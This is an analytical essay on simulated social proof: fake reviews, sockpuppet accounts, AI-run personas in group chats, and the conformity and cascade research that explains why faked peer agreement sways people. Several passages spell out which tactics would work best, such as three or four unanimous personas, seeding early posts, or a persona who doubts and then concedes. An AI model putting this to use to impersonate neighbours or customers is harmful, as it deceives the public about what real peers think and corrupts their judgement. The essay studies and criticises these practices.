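# Simulated Social Proof: Should AI Models Refuse to Fake Peer Agreement?

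## What simulated social proof is

Social proof is the practice of treating what other people think or do as evidence of what is true, good or acceptable. For example, a visitor to a strange town might pick the fuller of two restaurants, and a hotel guest might reuse a towel after reading that most guests do. The psychologist Robert Cialdini popularised the term in the 1980s. In W. P. Carey School's *The gentle science of persuasion, part three* (2007), he says the effect is stronger when the other people are numerous and when they resemble the person they influence. Conformity experiments going back to the 1930s broadly support this. Following others is usually sensible, since nobody can test every restaurant and the people already eating may know which ones are good.

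Social proof is simulated when someone invents its apparent sources, or controls them while they appear independent. A restaurant owner can simulate it by paying actors to fill the tables or by writing forty glowing reviews under forty names. The practice is much older than computers. Theatres planted people in the audience to start the applause, and Walt Whitman secretly reviewed his own books. An AI assistant can now write the forty reviews in about a minute, each in a different voice, and the companies that make assistants have to decide whether they should do so.

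Other terms mean roughly the same thing as simulated social proof. Critics of manipulative web design use "fake social proof", and researchers who study AI and politics prefer "synthetic consensus". The computer scientist Daniel Thilo Schroeder, quoted in UBC's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), describes synthetic consensus as "the illusion that everyone agrees, engineered at scale".

### Claims about the world and claims about peers

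"This café is good" is a claim about the world, while "Forty customers liked it" is a claim about peers, meaning what people in the reader's own position thought, chose or experienced. Either claim can be true when the other is false. Forty real customers can love a café with a filthy kitchen, and a café can serve the best coffee in the city even if its forty admirers are invented, so tasting the coffee can't show whether the reviews are real.

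The US Supreme Court considered a very similar separation in a 1965 case about shaving cream. Television commercials for Colgate's Rapid Shave appeared to show a razor stripping sandpaper clean moments after the cream went on. Real sandpaper needed about 80 minutes of soaking, so the commercials used sand stuck to plexiglass. By the time the case reached the Court, nobody contested the soaking time. The remaining question was whether, if the cream could shave sandpaper and the company had really run the test, it would still be deceptive to let viewers believe they were watching that test themselves.

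The companies argued that it was not, because buyers care whether the product performs, not how the message arrives. Chief Justice Earl Warren (1965) rejected this argument in *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.* He put the mock-up in the same class as a false testimonial or a false certificate. He reasoned that in all of these cases the product claim may be true, but the seller has falsely told people that they have something better than the seller's word to rely on.

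The ruling interprets an American statute on commercial practices (many countries now have laws against the cruder kinds of fake endorsement), so it does not settle what an AI assistant may write for a political campaign or a residents' group. But its reasoning readily applies to peers. A customer's praise is stronger evidence than a seller's, because the seller would praise the product in any case and the customer has nothing to gain. Inventing a customer makes the seller's own praise look like that stronger evidence.

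Suppose a resident is twice as likely to support a building plan if it would be good for the street as if it would be bad. One resident's support then doubles the odds that the plan is good, and support from four residents who made up their minds separately multiplies those odds by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16. If the developer wrote all four messages, the support would have appeared whether the plan was good or bad, so the correct multiplier is 1. A reader who takes the four for real neighbours overestimates the odds by a factor of 16, even if every sentence in the messages is accurate. Real neighbours talk to one another, so their support usually multiplies the odds by less than 16, but the reader would still overestimate the odds. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) explains that pooled judgements can outperform experts only if the judgements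 are independent, and that personas run by one operator have no independence.

### Fake reviews, coordinated personas and seeded group chats

Fake reviews are the most familiar form. A seller posts praise, or a competitor posts complaints, in the name of customers who never bought the product. Invented sales notices are another form. Deceptive Patterns' *Fake social proof*, an entry in an online catalogue of manipulative design, describes a plug-in for web shops called Sales Pop, which displayed messages such as "Alycia in San Francisco just bought item x 4 minutes ago". Shop owners could set it to generate the place and time at random.

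Coordinated personas are accounts, each with its own name and history, that join a public discussion on behalf of one operator. Such an account is usually called a sockpuppet, because its operator uses a false identity to appear to be someone else. For *An Army of Me*, Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) searched the comment sections of nine websites, including CNN's, and found 3,656 accounts that repeatedly posted in the same discussions, from the same internet address, within fifteen minutes of each other. The paper quotes an exchange in which one account calls a blog post possibly the best it has ever read, another accepts the compliment and complains about critics, and a third commenter tells the author to stop talking to himself.

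Kumar and colleagues apply the word sockpuppet to any account whose owner has a second one, which is wider than the usual meaning, and the extra width turned out to be informative. Some owners gave their accounts similar names and hid nothing. Others posed as separate people. In about 30 percent of pairs one account backed up the other, and those owners tended to be posing. In about 10 percent one account attacked the other, and there the owners were no more likely than usual to pose. So a second account is harmless enough in itself, and the false identity starts to matter when the owner wants to be seen agreeing with somebody. (The search relied on shared internet addresses, so an operator careful enough to disguise them would have escaped it.)

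In a seeded group chat, the organiser invents or controls some of the members in order to sway the real ones. The security firm Check Point documented an investment scam, begun in October 2025, that used text messages to draw people into WhatsApp groups of around 90 participants. Two "experts" led the discussion, while the other members asked convenient questions, posted their profits and never disagreed. Some wrote to the victim privately, as one small investor to another. This went on for weeks before anybody mentioned a deposit. Check Point found that the members had unreachable internet phone numbers and profile pictures with no trace elsewhere online. The evidence that the group was fake is strong, but Check Point, which sells protection against such scams, only inferred from the pattern of the messages that language models ran the personas. A chat also gives the operator an advantage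 over a page of reviews, because the victim can ask another member a question and get an answer.

Astroturfing is presenting a sponsored or centrally run campaign as spontaneous support from ordinary people. The American senator Lloyd Bentsen is credited with the usage. In 1985, after receiving a heap of letters arranged by insurance companies, he remarked that a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf, the brand of artificial grass. An organiser can run such a campaign with sockpuppet accounts or with real people. Sledge (2026), in *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI*, reports a case from Knoxville, Tennessee, where residents had turned against licence-plate cameras made by the company Flock. A nonprofit working in partnership with Flock texted residents and offered them AI help with drafting an email to officials. One recipient, Ashley Smith, noticed that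 the tool supplied text only if she said she supported the cameras.

Smith accused the company of manufacturing "fake neighbors", which seems slightly wrong, because anyone who sent one of those emails was a real person who had chosen to send it. The nonprofit says it helped residents share their experiences with decision-makers. But the arrangement distorted the balance of opinion that officials saw, because the number of emails would have depended partly on what residents thought and partly on which residents had been offered a ghostwriter. The arrangement could fairly be called astroturfing, but it is at most a borderline case of simulated social proof.

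### Persuasion, reports and open simulations

If a developer posts in the residents' chat under the company's name and argues as cleverly as it can that its plan will benefit the street, it is not simulating social proof, even if it exaggerates. Everyone knows who is speaking, and the message makes no claim about what the neighbours think.

Accurate reports do make such a claim, often with the open aim of influencing people. Cialdini tested a hotel sign that told guests most people who had stayed in the room recycled their linens, and it worked much better than other signs. The W. P. Carey School article also describes a 1982 study in which door-to-door fundraisers showed residents a list of neighbours who had already given. The longer the list, the more likely residents were to donate. Both uses of social proof are honest as long as the guests and donors exist and did what the sign or list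 says.

The strictest report of this kind is probably a vote. Sanchez (2026), in *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*, looks at 41 local ballot measures on data centres from November 2026. Americans voted to limit development in 40 of them. Every voter is on a register, officials count every vote once, and nobody can produce 20,000 votes overnight. Sanchez contrasts these votes with comments sent to planning departments, which AI has made easier to produce and much harder to trust.

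A simulation is not simulated social proof when its audience knows what it is. In one body of research, language models play survey respondents or the users of an imitation social network. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) disputes how far such personas can stand in for real populations, but nobody reading the study takes the respondents for people. If a consultant runs the same simulated survey and publishes the result as "62 percent of residents approve", without disclosing that the residents were software, the same numbers become simulated social proof. Schroeder and colleagues take a similar view of AI tools for taking part in public debate, which may widen participation by helping people past a language barrier or a lack of time, provided that their use is disclosed and they impersonate nobody.

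### A neighbourhood chat

Suppose a developer wants to build a block of flats on a disused car park, and residents of a nearby street are discussing the plan in their group chat. Two have said they are in favour and four have said they are against. The developer asks its AI assistant to invent four more residents who like the plan and to write their messages. The assistant invents a retired bus driver, a nurse who works nights, a father of two and a woman who has rented on the street for ten years, and all four join the chat. Anyone reading it now counts six residents in favour and four against.

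Everything the four say about the building is true. It will have a doctor's surgery on the ground floor, and the plans keep the old trees. The developer may also be right that the street would be better off. The only false claim is that four neighbours have looked at the plan and support it, and that claim has turned a minority into a majority.

The developer could reasonably say that the flats' future tenants are missing from the chat, but it does not know what those tenants think. The people who speak up about new housing are seldom a fair sample. Sanchez cites a study of 115 California cities in which those who spoke at public hearings were older, whiter, more often male and more likely to own their homes than the community around them. Perhaps the invented nurse does speak for a real one, but using the four personas lets the developer avoid asking real tenants, who might disagree. It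 could instead ask some prospective tenants and report their answers, or make the argument about missing voices under its own name.

Something close to this may have happened in Cardiff in late 2026. *An AI sock puppet might be Cardiff data centre's only supporter* (Gogarty, 2026) describes a planned data centre that had drawn more than 3,000 objections and two listed comments in support, one of them apparently misfiled. Then an account in the name of Tomos Owen began posting in favour in a local Facebook group. Its profile picture showed a bearded man beside a tractor with oddly angled wheels. Group members ran the picture through a detector, which flagged it as AI-generated. The account was days old, and most of its friends looked like bots. The developer's public relations firm said that Owen had "nothing to do with us", and nobody has established who ran the account or whether a language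 model wrote its posts. The account failed immediately as persuasion, but four plausible accounts in a small chat would be harder to spot than one clumsy newcomer among thousands of objectors.

### What language models change

People used to have to run personas by hand, which limited how many one operator could maintain. Reviews by the same author tend to sound alike, and Kumar and colleagues found that two accounts with the same owner wrote more like each other than like ordinary users. Someone also had to remember each persona's details, such as which one had children or a bad knee, and be awake to answer when a sceptic asked a question.

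Language models can do most of the work of running fake personas. They can easily give each persona a different voice. A model with a stored memory can also keep each persona's biography and opinions consistent over months, and it can reply to real members within seconds in the tone of the group. Schroeder and colleagues include these abilities in their definition of a malicious AI swarm, which is a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities that pursue a shared goal, vary what they say, adapt as people respond, and need little human supervision. Check Point judged that AI had cut the cost of running the fake investors it investigated, who chatted in fluent Hebrew.

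Fully capable swarms are still mostly a forecast. UBC described them as theoretical in January 2026, and in October *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) called their full capabilities "emerging rather than entrenched", although smaller operations with fake personas are well documented. The neighbourhood chat is possible without a swarm, because an ordinary assistant can easily write a few weeks of messages for four characters.

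"Capability" here means a service that a model can perform on request, such as writing the forty reviews or keeping the nurse in character when a neighbour asks which hospital she works at. The word doesn't describe the model's inclinations, and a model may have the capability but decline the request because its developer trained it to. Much legitimate work needs the same capability. A web designer needs placeholder reviews to test a page, a novelist needs a quarrel among neighbours, and a nervous councillor may want to rehearse in front of an invented hostile audience. The assistant often has only the request as evidence of where the text will end up, which makes it hard to determine which requests it should decline.

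## Why the apparent views of peers change people's judgement

An undecided resident opens the neighbourhood chat and finds six people in favour of a plan to build flats. She has two reasons to move towards their view. They may know something about the plan that she doesn't, and she may not want to be the one who argues with people she has to live near.

Psychologists have distinguished two kinds of social influence since 1955, when Deutsch and Gerard named them in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence is accepting what others say as evidence about reality. Normative influence is conforming to what others expect, for instance to avoid ridicule. The two usually occur together, but a juror can vote with the rest while privately disagreeing, and a chess player can learn from an opponent she has no wish to please. Fake reviews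 should work mainly through informational influence, since few readers care what the reviewers think of them, while a group chat can work through both.

### Asch's lines

Deutsch and Gerard were building on an experiment that the psychologist Solomon Asch describes in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955). Seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and compared lines. The experimenter showed them one card with a single vertical line and another with three, and they said in turn which of the three matched. The wrong lines were off by at least three quarters of an inch, and people who did the task alone made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time. All but one of the students were working for Asch, and they gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. The remaining student sat near the end of the row, so he heard almost all of their answers before he gave his own.

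Asch put 123 students in that seat. They accepted the group's wrong answer in 36.8 percent of the critical rounds. About a quarter of them never gave in, some gave in nearly every time, and most went on as they had begun. Asch also varied the number of opponents:

| Opponents | Wrong answers (percent) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 13.6 |
| 3 | 31.8 |
| 4 | 35.1 |
| 6 | 35.2 |
| 7 | 37.1 |
| 9 | 35.1 |
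| 15 | 31.2 |

The pressure to conform was nearly at its strongest with three opponents. If the same holds outside the laboratory, someone who wants to fake a consensus in a small group needs only three or four personas, and adding dozens more would have very little further effect.

The majority's unanimity mattered more than its size. When Asch gave the student one partner who answered truthfully, errors fell to a quarter of their former level. Errors also fell, to 9 percent, when a dissenter always picked a line that was even further off than the majority's choice. Students felt warmly towards a truthful partner but denied that he had made them independent. If he joined the majority after six rounds, they began to yield about as often as students who had never had a partner.

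The neighbourhood chat therefore puts less pressure on people to conform than Asch's classroom did, because its four real opponents are still there and anyone who dislikes the plan can see that others do too. The investment chats that Check Point investigated are much closer to the classroom, because their invented members never disagreed.

Asch's figures include only students who were fooled. In the few cases where a student suspected collusion, Asch stopped the experiment and left out the results. So the error rate measures the effect of a fake majority when it goes unnoticed, but it doesn't measure how often one would go unnoticed elsewhere.

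### Separating the two kinds of influence

Deutsch and Gerard repeated the line task with 101 students at New York University and varied the setting. Each student faced 24 critical rounds. Students who sat in a row with three accomplices made an average of 7.08 errors in the direction of the group. In another version, students sat in separate cubicles, answered by pressing buttons, and watched lamps that supposedly showed what three other students had chosen. A hidden accomplice controlled the lamps. These students made an average of 5.92 such errors.

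Removing the faces and voices cut errors by only about a sixth. Much of what remained was probably informational, because the students had less reason to worry about how they looked and still treated the lamps as evidence. The split isn't clean, though. Some students hadn't realised that the others couldn't identify their answers. But the experiment does make it clear that apparent peers can be effective with almost no human presence at all. (Experimenters have since put AI speakers in the accomplices' place.)

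A third version kept the cubicles and lamps, but the students were told that they were a team and that the five teams with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. Errors rose to 12.47, about half of the critical rounds, even though every wrong answer hurt the team's chances. Seven of the fifteen students mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, while nobody did in the version without teams. A residents' chat is probably more like the team than a row of strangers, since its members share a street and will meet again.

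The best protection was having students in the cubicles write down their own answer before seeing the lamps, on a sheet they later threw away. Their errors fell from 5.92 to 1.37. For the same reason, someone who has formed a view of the flats before opening the chat should be harder to sway.

### Replications, payment and political opinions

Later experiments also found the effect, although on average it was smaller than Asch reported. Bond and Smith's *Culture and Conformity* (1996) pooled 133 experiments that used his line task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. The average error rate was 29 percent, and 25 percent in the studies that copied his method most closely. Conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s, and it was higher in countries where people tend to put the group's goals before their own.

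Bond and Smith also give some reason to doubt that the pressure stops growing at three opponents. They fitted three curves to the American studies, and a straight line, which never levels off, fitted about as well as the other two. The same studies found less conformity when the majority came from a group the participant didn't belong to, which agrees with Cialdini's claim that people follow those who resemble them. That result wasn't significant across all 17 countries, but a more recent Bosnian replication listed in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* found it again. The developer's choice of a nurse and a long-standing tenant, rather than four property investors, would therefore probably help the deception.

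Asch's students may have gone along with the group because they had nothing to lose by being wrong. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, tested this at the University of Bern, with five accomplices around each real participant. Students who earned nothing for accuracy went along with the wrong answer 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those who earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer. The payment was small, and Franzen and Mader leave open whether a larger one would remove the effect.

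In theory, paying people for correct answers should weaken one kind of influence and strengthen the other. People can lose money by going along with others for the sake of appearances, but on a hard question they also have more reason to use whatever evidence they can find, including other people's answers. Earlier experiments that Franzen and Mader review fit this quite well. In a 1996 study of eyewitness judgements by Robert Baron and colleagues, payment roughly halved conformity when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. In an online trivia quiz, people followed the most popular answer more often when money was at stake. This explanation is tentative, because Franzen and Mader regard the evidence on payment as contradictory and the eyewitness study had only 90 participants. If it is right, people who are trying hard to make a difficult decision correctly could be especially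 susceptible to invented peers.

Franzen and Mader then asked the same students five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. The accomplices all said yes or all said no, at random. When they said trade unions should have more power, 72 percent of the real participants agreed, compared with 29 percent when they said no. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. This is the gap we would see if 38 percent of people echoed the group whichever way it leaned and the rest answered as they would have alone, so we can reasonably compare it with the 33 percent for lines. However, the questions were mild and many students may never have thought about them before, so the result doesn't show that a few strangers could sway as many people with firm political views.

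These answers also don't show what the students believed, because the students gave them aloud. Researchers usually try to separate public compliance from private belief by comparing participants who answer in private with others who answer in public. But *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* points out that the two groups contain different people, and that answering privately while everyone else answers aloud is itself an odd situation. Bond and Smith found no significant difference in conformity based on whether the majority would learn the participant's answer, but only 14 of their 133 experiments had concealed it. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, cite some evidence of lasting change, from an experiment in which people's political attitudes stayed changed after they had faced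 a unanimous opposing group.

Whether anyone's private beliefs change may not matter much to the developer. If a resident posts "fair enough, I suppose" to keep the peace, the next reader still sees one more person agreeing.

### What four independent voices are worth

Following the group in Asch's experiment looks foolish because participants could see the right answer for themselves. The merits of a building plan are less obvious, so a careful reasoner should give some weight to what the neighbours think.

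Suppose our undecided resident starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the flats would be good for the street. Suppose also that each neighbour judges such things correctly 60 percent of the time, and so has a 60 percent chance of supporting a good plan and a 40 percent chance of supporting a bad one. One neighbour's support then multiplies the odds that the flats would be good by 60/40, or 1.5. Support from four neighbours who judged independently multiplies the odds by 1.5 four times, which raises them from even to about 5 to 1, or a probability of 84 percent.

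The same four messages can have other origins:

| Who is behind the four messages | Odds that the plan is good | Justified belief |
|---|---|---|
| Four neighbours who judged separately | 5 to 1 | 84 percent |
| One honest neighbour posting under four names | 1.5 to 1 | 60 percent |
| A developer who would post them whatever the plan was like | 1 to 1 | 50 percent |

A reader who takes the messages at face value arrives at 84 percent in every case. Wrongly treating them as independent therefore produces an error of 24 percentage points if one honest neighbour wrote them all, and 34 points if the developer did.

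The chat also contains six real opinions, two in favour of the plan and four against. The net two against give odds of 1 to 2.25, or a 31 percent chance, that the plan is good. Adding the four invented supporters makes it a net two in favour, which raises the chance to 69 percent. The resident now thinks the plan is probably good instead of probably bad, even though she reasoned correctly from the opinions she could see.

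Her response to the messages was understandable. Deutsch and Gerard note that people learn from birth that others' judgements are often reliable evidence, and she had no way of checking who had written the messages.

Even a little suspicion that the newcomers are fake should make their support much less persuasive. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that one person controls all four and will have them all support the plan. Four independent neighbours would all support a good plan only 13 percent of the time, and a bad one 3 percent of the time. Unanimous support should therefore raise her suspicion from 10 percent to 59 percent, and her confidence in the plan should reach only 64 percent instead of 84. If the four are real, they have lost most of their influence because somebody else might have invented them.

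People don't follow this arithmetic closely. It implies that three independent opinions would multiply the odds by about 3.4 and fifteen by more than 400, yet Asch's students yielded about equally often to groups of three and fifteen. They may have assumed that many members of a large unanimous group were copying each other, or the pressure may have been mostly social, in which case three people could exert nearly as much of it as fifteen.

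Interviews after the experiment support the social explanation for at least some of the students. Many of those who yielded went along with the majority even though they suspected that the others were "sheep" following the first speaker. If they were right, the majority's answers were not independent and together were worth only one opinion.

### Information cascades

People's opinions can also stop being independent even when everyone is honest. For example, residents might post about the flats one at a time. Each can read the earlier posts and also has a private impression, which is right 60 percent of the time.

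The first resident posts her own impression. If the second has the opposite impression, the evidence is evenly balanced, so assume he posts his own. Now suppose the first two support the plan and the third privately dislikes it. The two supporters give odds of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, in favour of the plan. Her own impression against it divides those odds by 1.5, leaving 1.5 to 1. On this evidence the plan is still probably good, so she posts her support despite her own impression. The fourth resident learns nothing from her post, because she would have posted it whatever her own impression was, so he and everyone after him are in the same position she was in.

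Economists call this an information cascade. A hundred residents may end up supporting the plan based on only two private impressions. The first two residents are both right 36 percent of the time and both wrong 16 percent of the time, and when they disagree, the process starts again. The residents therefore settle on the wrong answer in 16 of every 52 cases, or 31 percent of the time. If 101 residents had voted without seeing one another's opinions, the majority would have been wrong only about 2 percent of the time.

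Two invented supporters who post first are enough to start a cascade. Every real resident who arrives later has good reason to agree, regardless of her own impression or the plan's merit. Anyone who checks the list of supporters will find that nearly all are real people who sincerely hold the opinion they expressed.

Cascades are fragile, however, because they rest on so little evidence. A resident who has studied the planning application and is right 80 percent of the time has odds of 4 to 1 that her view is correct, which is stronger than the crowd's 2.25 to 1. She will say what she thinks, and if the others know how well informed she is, her objection should outweigh all the earlier posts combined.

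### Songs and votes

Cascades are hard to identify in real life because a hit song has only one history, and nobody can see what would have happened if its first few listeners had been different people. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts dealt with this by running several histories at once. Their website offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most of whom came through a site for teenagers. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds" and also saw how many times earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song.

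In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular, and the unpopular ones less so, than among people who saw no download counts. Different songs also became hits in different worlds. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which ranked the songs by downloads instead of placing them at random on the page. Quality still had some effect. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the people who saw no counts, and found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

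They say this resembles information cascades but is not identical to them, partly because the cascade models concern choices between two options. Participants could also play a song before deciding, so they had better evidence than a resident with a vague impression of some flats. The experiment varied whether people could see their peers' choices, but every download count was accurate, so it did not test what would happen if somebody forged the counts.

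Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, forged votes with the cooperation of a social news site whose users vote comments up or down. The study followed 101,281 comments over five months (UPI, 2013). The researchers gave some of the comments, chosen at random, a forged first vote. Because the choice was random, any later difference in ratings had to come from that vote and not from the comments' quality.

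A false positive vote made further positive ratings 32 percent more likely, and comments that received one finished with ratings 25 percent higher. False negative votes mostly had no lasting effect, because other users corrected them. False positive votes raised ratings partly by changing people's opinions and partly by leading more people to vote, on a site where users already tended to vote positively. The effect also varied by topic. Voting on a comment costs nothing, unlike making a purchase, so the size of the effect may not carry over to decisions that people take more seriously.

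A worse option that takes an early lead doesn't always keep it. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option can recover if enough people choose on merit instead of following the crowd. Their choices give later arrivals a reason to do the same, until the better option takes the lead. In the chat, this depends on residents looking at the plans themselves and saying what they found.

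### Mistaken beliefs about what neighbours think

Invented peers can also change what people consider acceptable. A perceived norm is what someone believes most of their peers think or do, and it can be badly wrong. In pluralistic ignorance, for example, most people privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others reject it.

For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott surveyed 500 married men aged 18 to 35 at a hotel in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, in sessions of 30 men from the same part of the city. In the anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in the room agreed, even though the average participant knew 15 of the other 29 and the closest guess won a prize.

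The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Afterwards, every man chose between a five-dollar gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. Among the men who had seen the figure, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of those who hadn't. All of the increase came from men who had guessed too low.

Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men again. Among those who had seen the figure, 16 percent said their wives had applied for a job outside the home and 6 percent said their wives had interviewed for one, compared with 6 percent and 1 percent of the others. The study was too small to detect a change in employment, relied on men's reports about their wives, and lost about a quarter of its sample. A second experiment measured behaviour directly. A survey company offered about 300 women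 a choice between a job telephoning people from home and a better-paid job interviewing them in shopping malls. Telling the women that 82 percent of young married men supported women working outside the home raised the share who chose the malls from 18 percent to 33 percent. More of the women who were told this also turned up for the work.

Most of the men already approved of women working, so few needed persuading. Bursztyn and colleagues think the men came to see it as more socially acceptable, though the researchers didn't ask for the men's own opinions a second time and can't rule out that a few changed their minds. This looks like normative influence without anyone applying pressure, since the men had been adjusting their behaviour to disapproval that was mostly imaginary.

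The researchers showed the men a true figure. A false one would presumably have influenced the same belief, because the men had to take the number on trust. A campaign that used invented neighbours could persuade people that a common view is rare and embarrassing. Those who hold it might then keep quiet, making it look even rarer.

The finding has held up fairly well. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of male and female students at King Saud University, largely reproduced the underestimate, but found quite different patterns when it asked how women's work affects the family. In another national survey, Bursztyn and colleagues asked men how often they discussed the subject with male friends and relatives. Men who discussed it often had only small misperceptions, while those who rarely did had very large ones. An invented majority would probably sway people most on similar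 subjects, where they seldom hear what their real neighbours think.

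## What experiments with groups of AI speakers have found

Asch used a room of accomplices to study conformity, and Deutsch and Gerard got much of the same effect with lights that supposedly showed other participants' answers. Researchers can now use language models as the other speakers in a group chat. In nearly all of these experiments, participants know that the other speakers are AI, so the results may not apply to a chat where AI speakers are presented as real neighbours.

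The first experiments used robots. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) reviews the robot versions of Asch's experiment. One team found no significant conformity, another found some, and a third found that children went along with the robots while adults tended to resist.

### One, three or five agents

Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, asked people to discuss with one, three or five AI agents whether self-driving cars should be allowed on the roads and whether violent video games promote violence in young people. The paper gives its sample size as 94 in one place and 93 in another. The researchers told participants how many agents they would meet. The agents had cartoon faces, and they agreed with the participant on one question and disagreed on the other. Their arguments came from the same script in every condition, so a single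 agent made all the points that groups of three or five divided among themselves. Any difference between the conditions should therefore come from the number of speakers rather than from what they said.

On a six-point scale, people who faced three opposing agents moved 0.51 points towards them, while people who faced one moved 0.16 points away. Five opposing agents were not significantly more persuasive than one, and some participants who faced five moved further from the agents' position. Song and colleagues attribute this to reactance, the tendency to resist persuasion that feels like a threat to one's freedom to choose. That is plausible, but they did not measure reactance, and each condition had only about 30 people. When the agents agreed with the participant, five made opinions more extreme than three did.

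The researchers also asked whether people had felt any pressure to agree. One person who talked to a single agent said yes, as did four who talked to three agents and six who talked to five. One of the six compared the agents to a high school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". People in the five-agent group were on average about seven years younger than the others, and the younger people in that group tended to report more pressure, so age may account for some of the difference.

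Asch also found that three opponents were about as effective as a larger number. In *The More, The Stronger?* (2025), people discussed two paintings with either one or five agents, and five agents still shifted opinions more than one did.

### Unanimity, dissent and changes of side

Agents can also disagree with one another. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, put 127 British and American participants into a chat with three AI agents. Some participants faced three opposing agents throughout. Others had one opponent and two supporters. A third group began with one opponent and two supporters, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth. Every participant discussed a factual statement, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family, and a matter of preference, such as whether customers must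 always tip. They marked their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50 before the chat and after each of the four rounds.

On factual statements, people who faced unanimous opposition changed their answers the most. After every round, they had moved about 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations further than people in the gradual-switch condition, and after the last two rounds, about 0.7 further than people with a lone opponent. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores normally vary, and a difference of 0.8 is usually considered large.) On matters of preference, the three conditions hardly differed.

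These figures measure only how far people's views moved, so a move away from the agents counts as much as a move towards them. Once Lee and Lee took direction into account, the conditions no longer differed reliably. On factual statements, 46 percent of people facing unanimous opposition changed sides at least once, compared with 37 percent in the gradual-switch condition and 26 percent of those with a lone opponent. With about 40 people in each condition, gaps of that size could easily be due to chance. Unanimous AIs clearly unsettled people's views on questions of fact. They probably also won some people over, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

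Unanimity also made some people suspicious. One participant wrote, "It looked coordinated or scripted; why is no one raising a counterpoint?" In a shorter paper on the same experiment, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) describe people who inferred coordinated pressure from repetitive or unresponsive agents and then held their original view more firmly. Some participants with two supporters dismissed them as "yes-men" and saw the lone opponent as the independent one. When supporters changed sides without explanation, some people grew more confident, while others suspected the change was orchestrated.

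Participants trusted the unanimous agents much less than the mixed groups with a lone opponent. Suspicion may not be the reason, since most of the agents in the mixed groups agreed with the participants. A crowd of fake personas that never disagrees looks staged, but Asch's results suggest that adding even one dissenter would sharply reduce the pressure to conform.

One alternative is to have a persona doubt the advice at first and then accept it. Sasaki and Inaba tested this with 480 people in Japan. An AI persuader tried to convince each participant to eat more regular or balanced meals. In three of the four conditions, it also tried to convince a second agent, introduced as "Dialogue Agent 'Yuu'". Yuu began by raising doubts, then either accepted the advice in the third of five turns or never accepted it. In some conditions, Yuu and the participant first chatted about everyday habits such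 as sleep or exercise.

After such a chat, participants whose companion was persuaded changed their attitude by 0.63 points more, on a five-point scale, than participants whose companion stayed sceptical. But participants with no companion also changed by 0.36 points more than those with a sceptical one. The remaining difference of about 0.27 points between having a persuaded companion and having none wasn't statistically significant. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a sceptical companion hinders persuasion than that a persuaded one helps it. A persuaded companion did have more effect on people who had made small talk with it first.

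Participants also reported accepting the persuader's advice much more at the turn when Yuu gave in. But they made these ratings after the conversation and had practised spotting whether an agent had been persuaded, so they may have guessed what the researchers expected.

### Whether agreement among AIs counts as evidence

Song and colleagues concluded that groups of AI agents influence people only through social pressure. Participants reported more pressure when there were more agents, but did not report treating the agents' opinions as better information. Song and colleagues suggest that people assume several agents run on the same underlying system, so that hearing from five is like hearing from one five times. If so, the participants reasoned well, because agents that share a source deserve no more weight together than one would alone.

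Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, present their results as a counterexample. Their main experiment had 260 participants in Japan, who each made 50 predictions of one kind, either whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. They gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and gave a final answer. The AIs were separate statistical models, each right in exactly 70 percent of cases, and a language model put their reasons into words. Participants' first answers were right 64 percent of the time.

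Participants gave more accurate final answers on income and dating with three advisers than with one, but five gave no further benefit. Adding advisers did not generally make people rely on them more. Whether the advisers agreed mattered much more. The last three columns below show the percentage of initial disagreements with the majority in which participants switched to its answer. The second column shows how often the majority would be right if the advisers' errors were independent, as calculated rather than observed.

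| Advisers for and against | Majority right, if independent (percent) | Switched: income | Switched: reoffending | Switched: dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 93 | 84 | 56 | 63 |
| 2 to 1 | 70 | 44 | 28 | 35 |
| 5 to 0 | 99 | 88 | 67 | 65 |
| 4 to 1 | 93 | 74 | 38 | 42 |
| 3 to 2 | 70 | 30 | 21 | 28 |

Agreement was informative in this experiment, and people were right to give a unanimous panel more weight than a divided one. But doing so also made them more likely to abandon a correct answer when the panel was wrong. On the income task, participants whose first answer was correct kept it only 21 percent of the time when all three advisers agreed on the wrong answer, compared with 60 percent when the advisers were divided.

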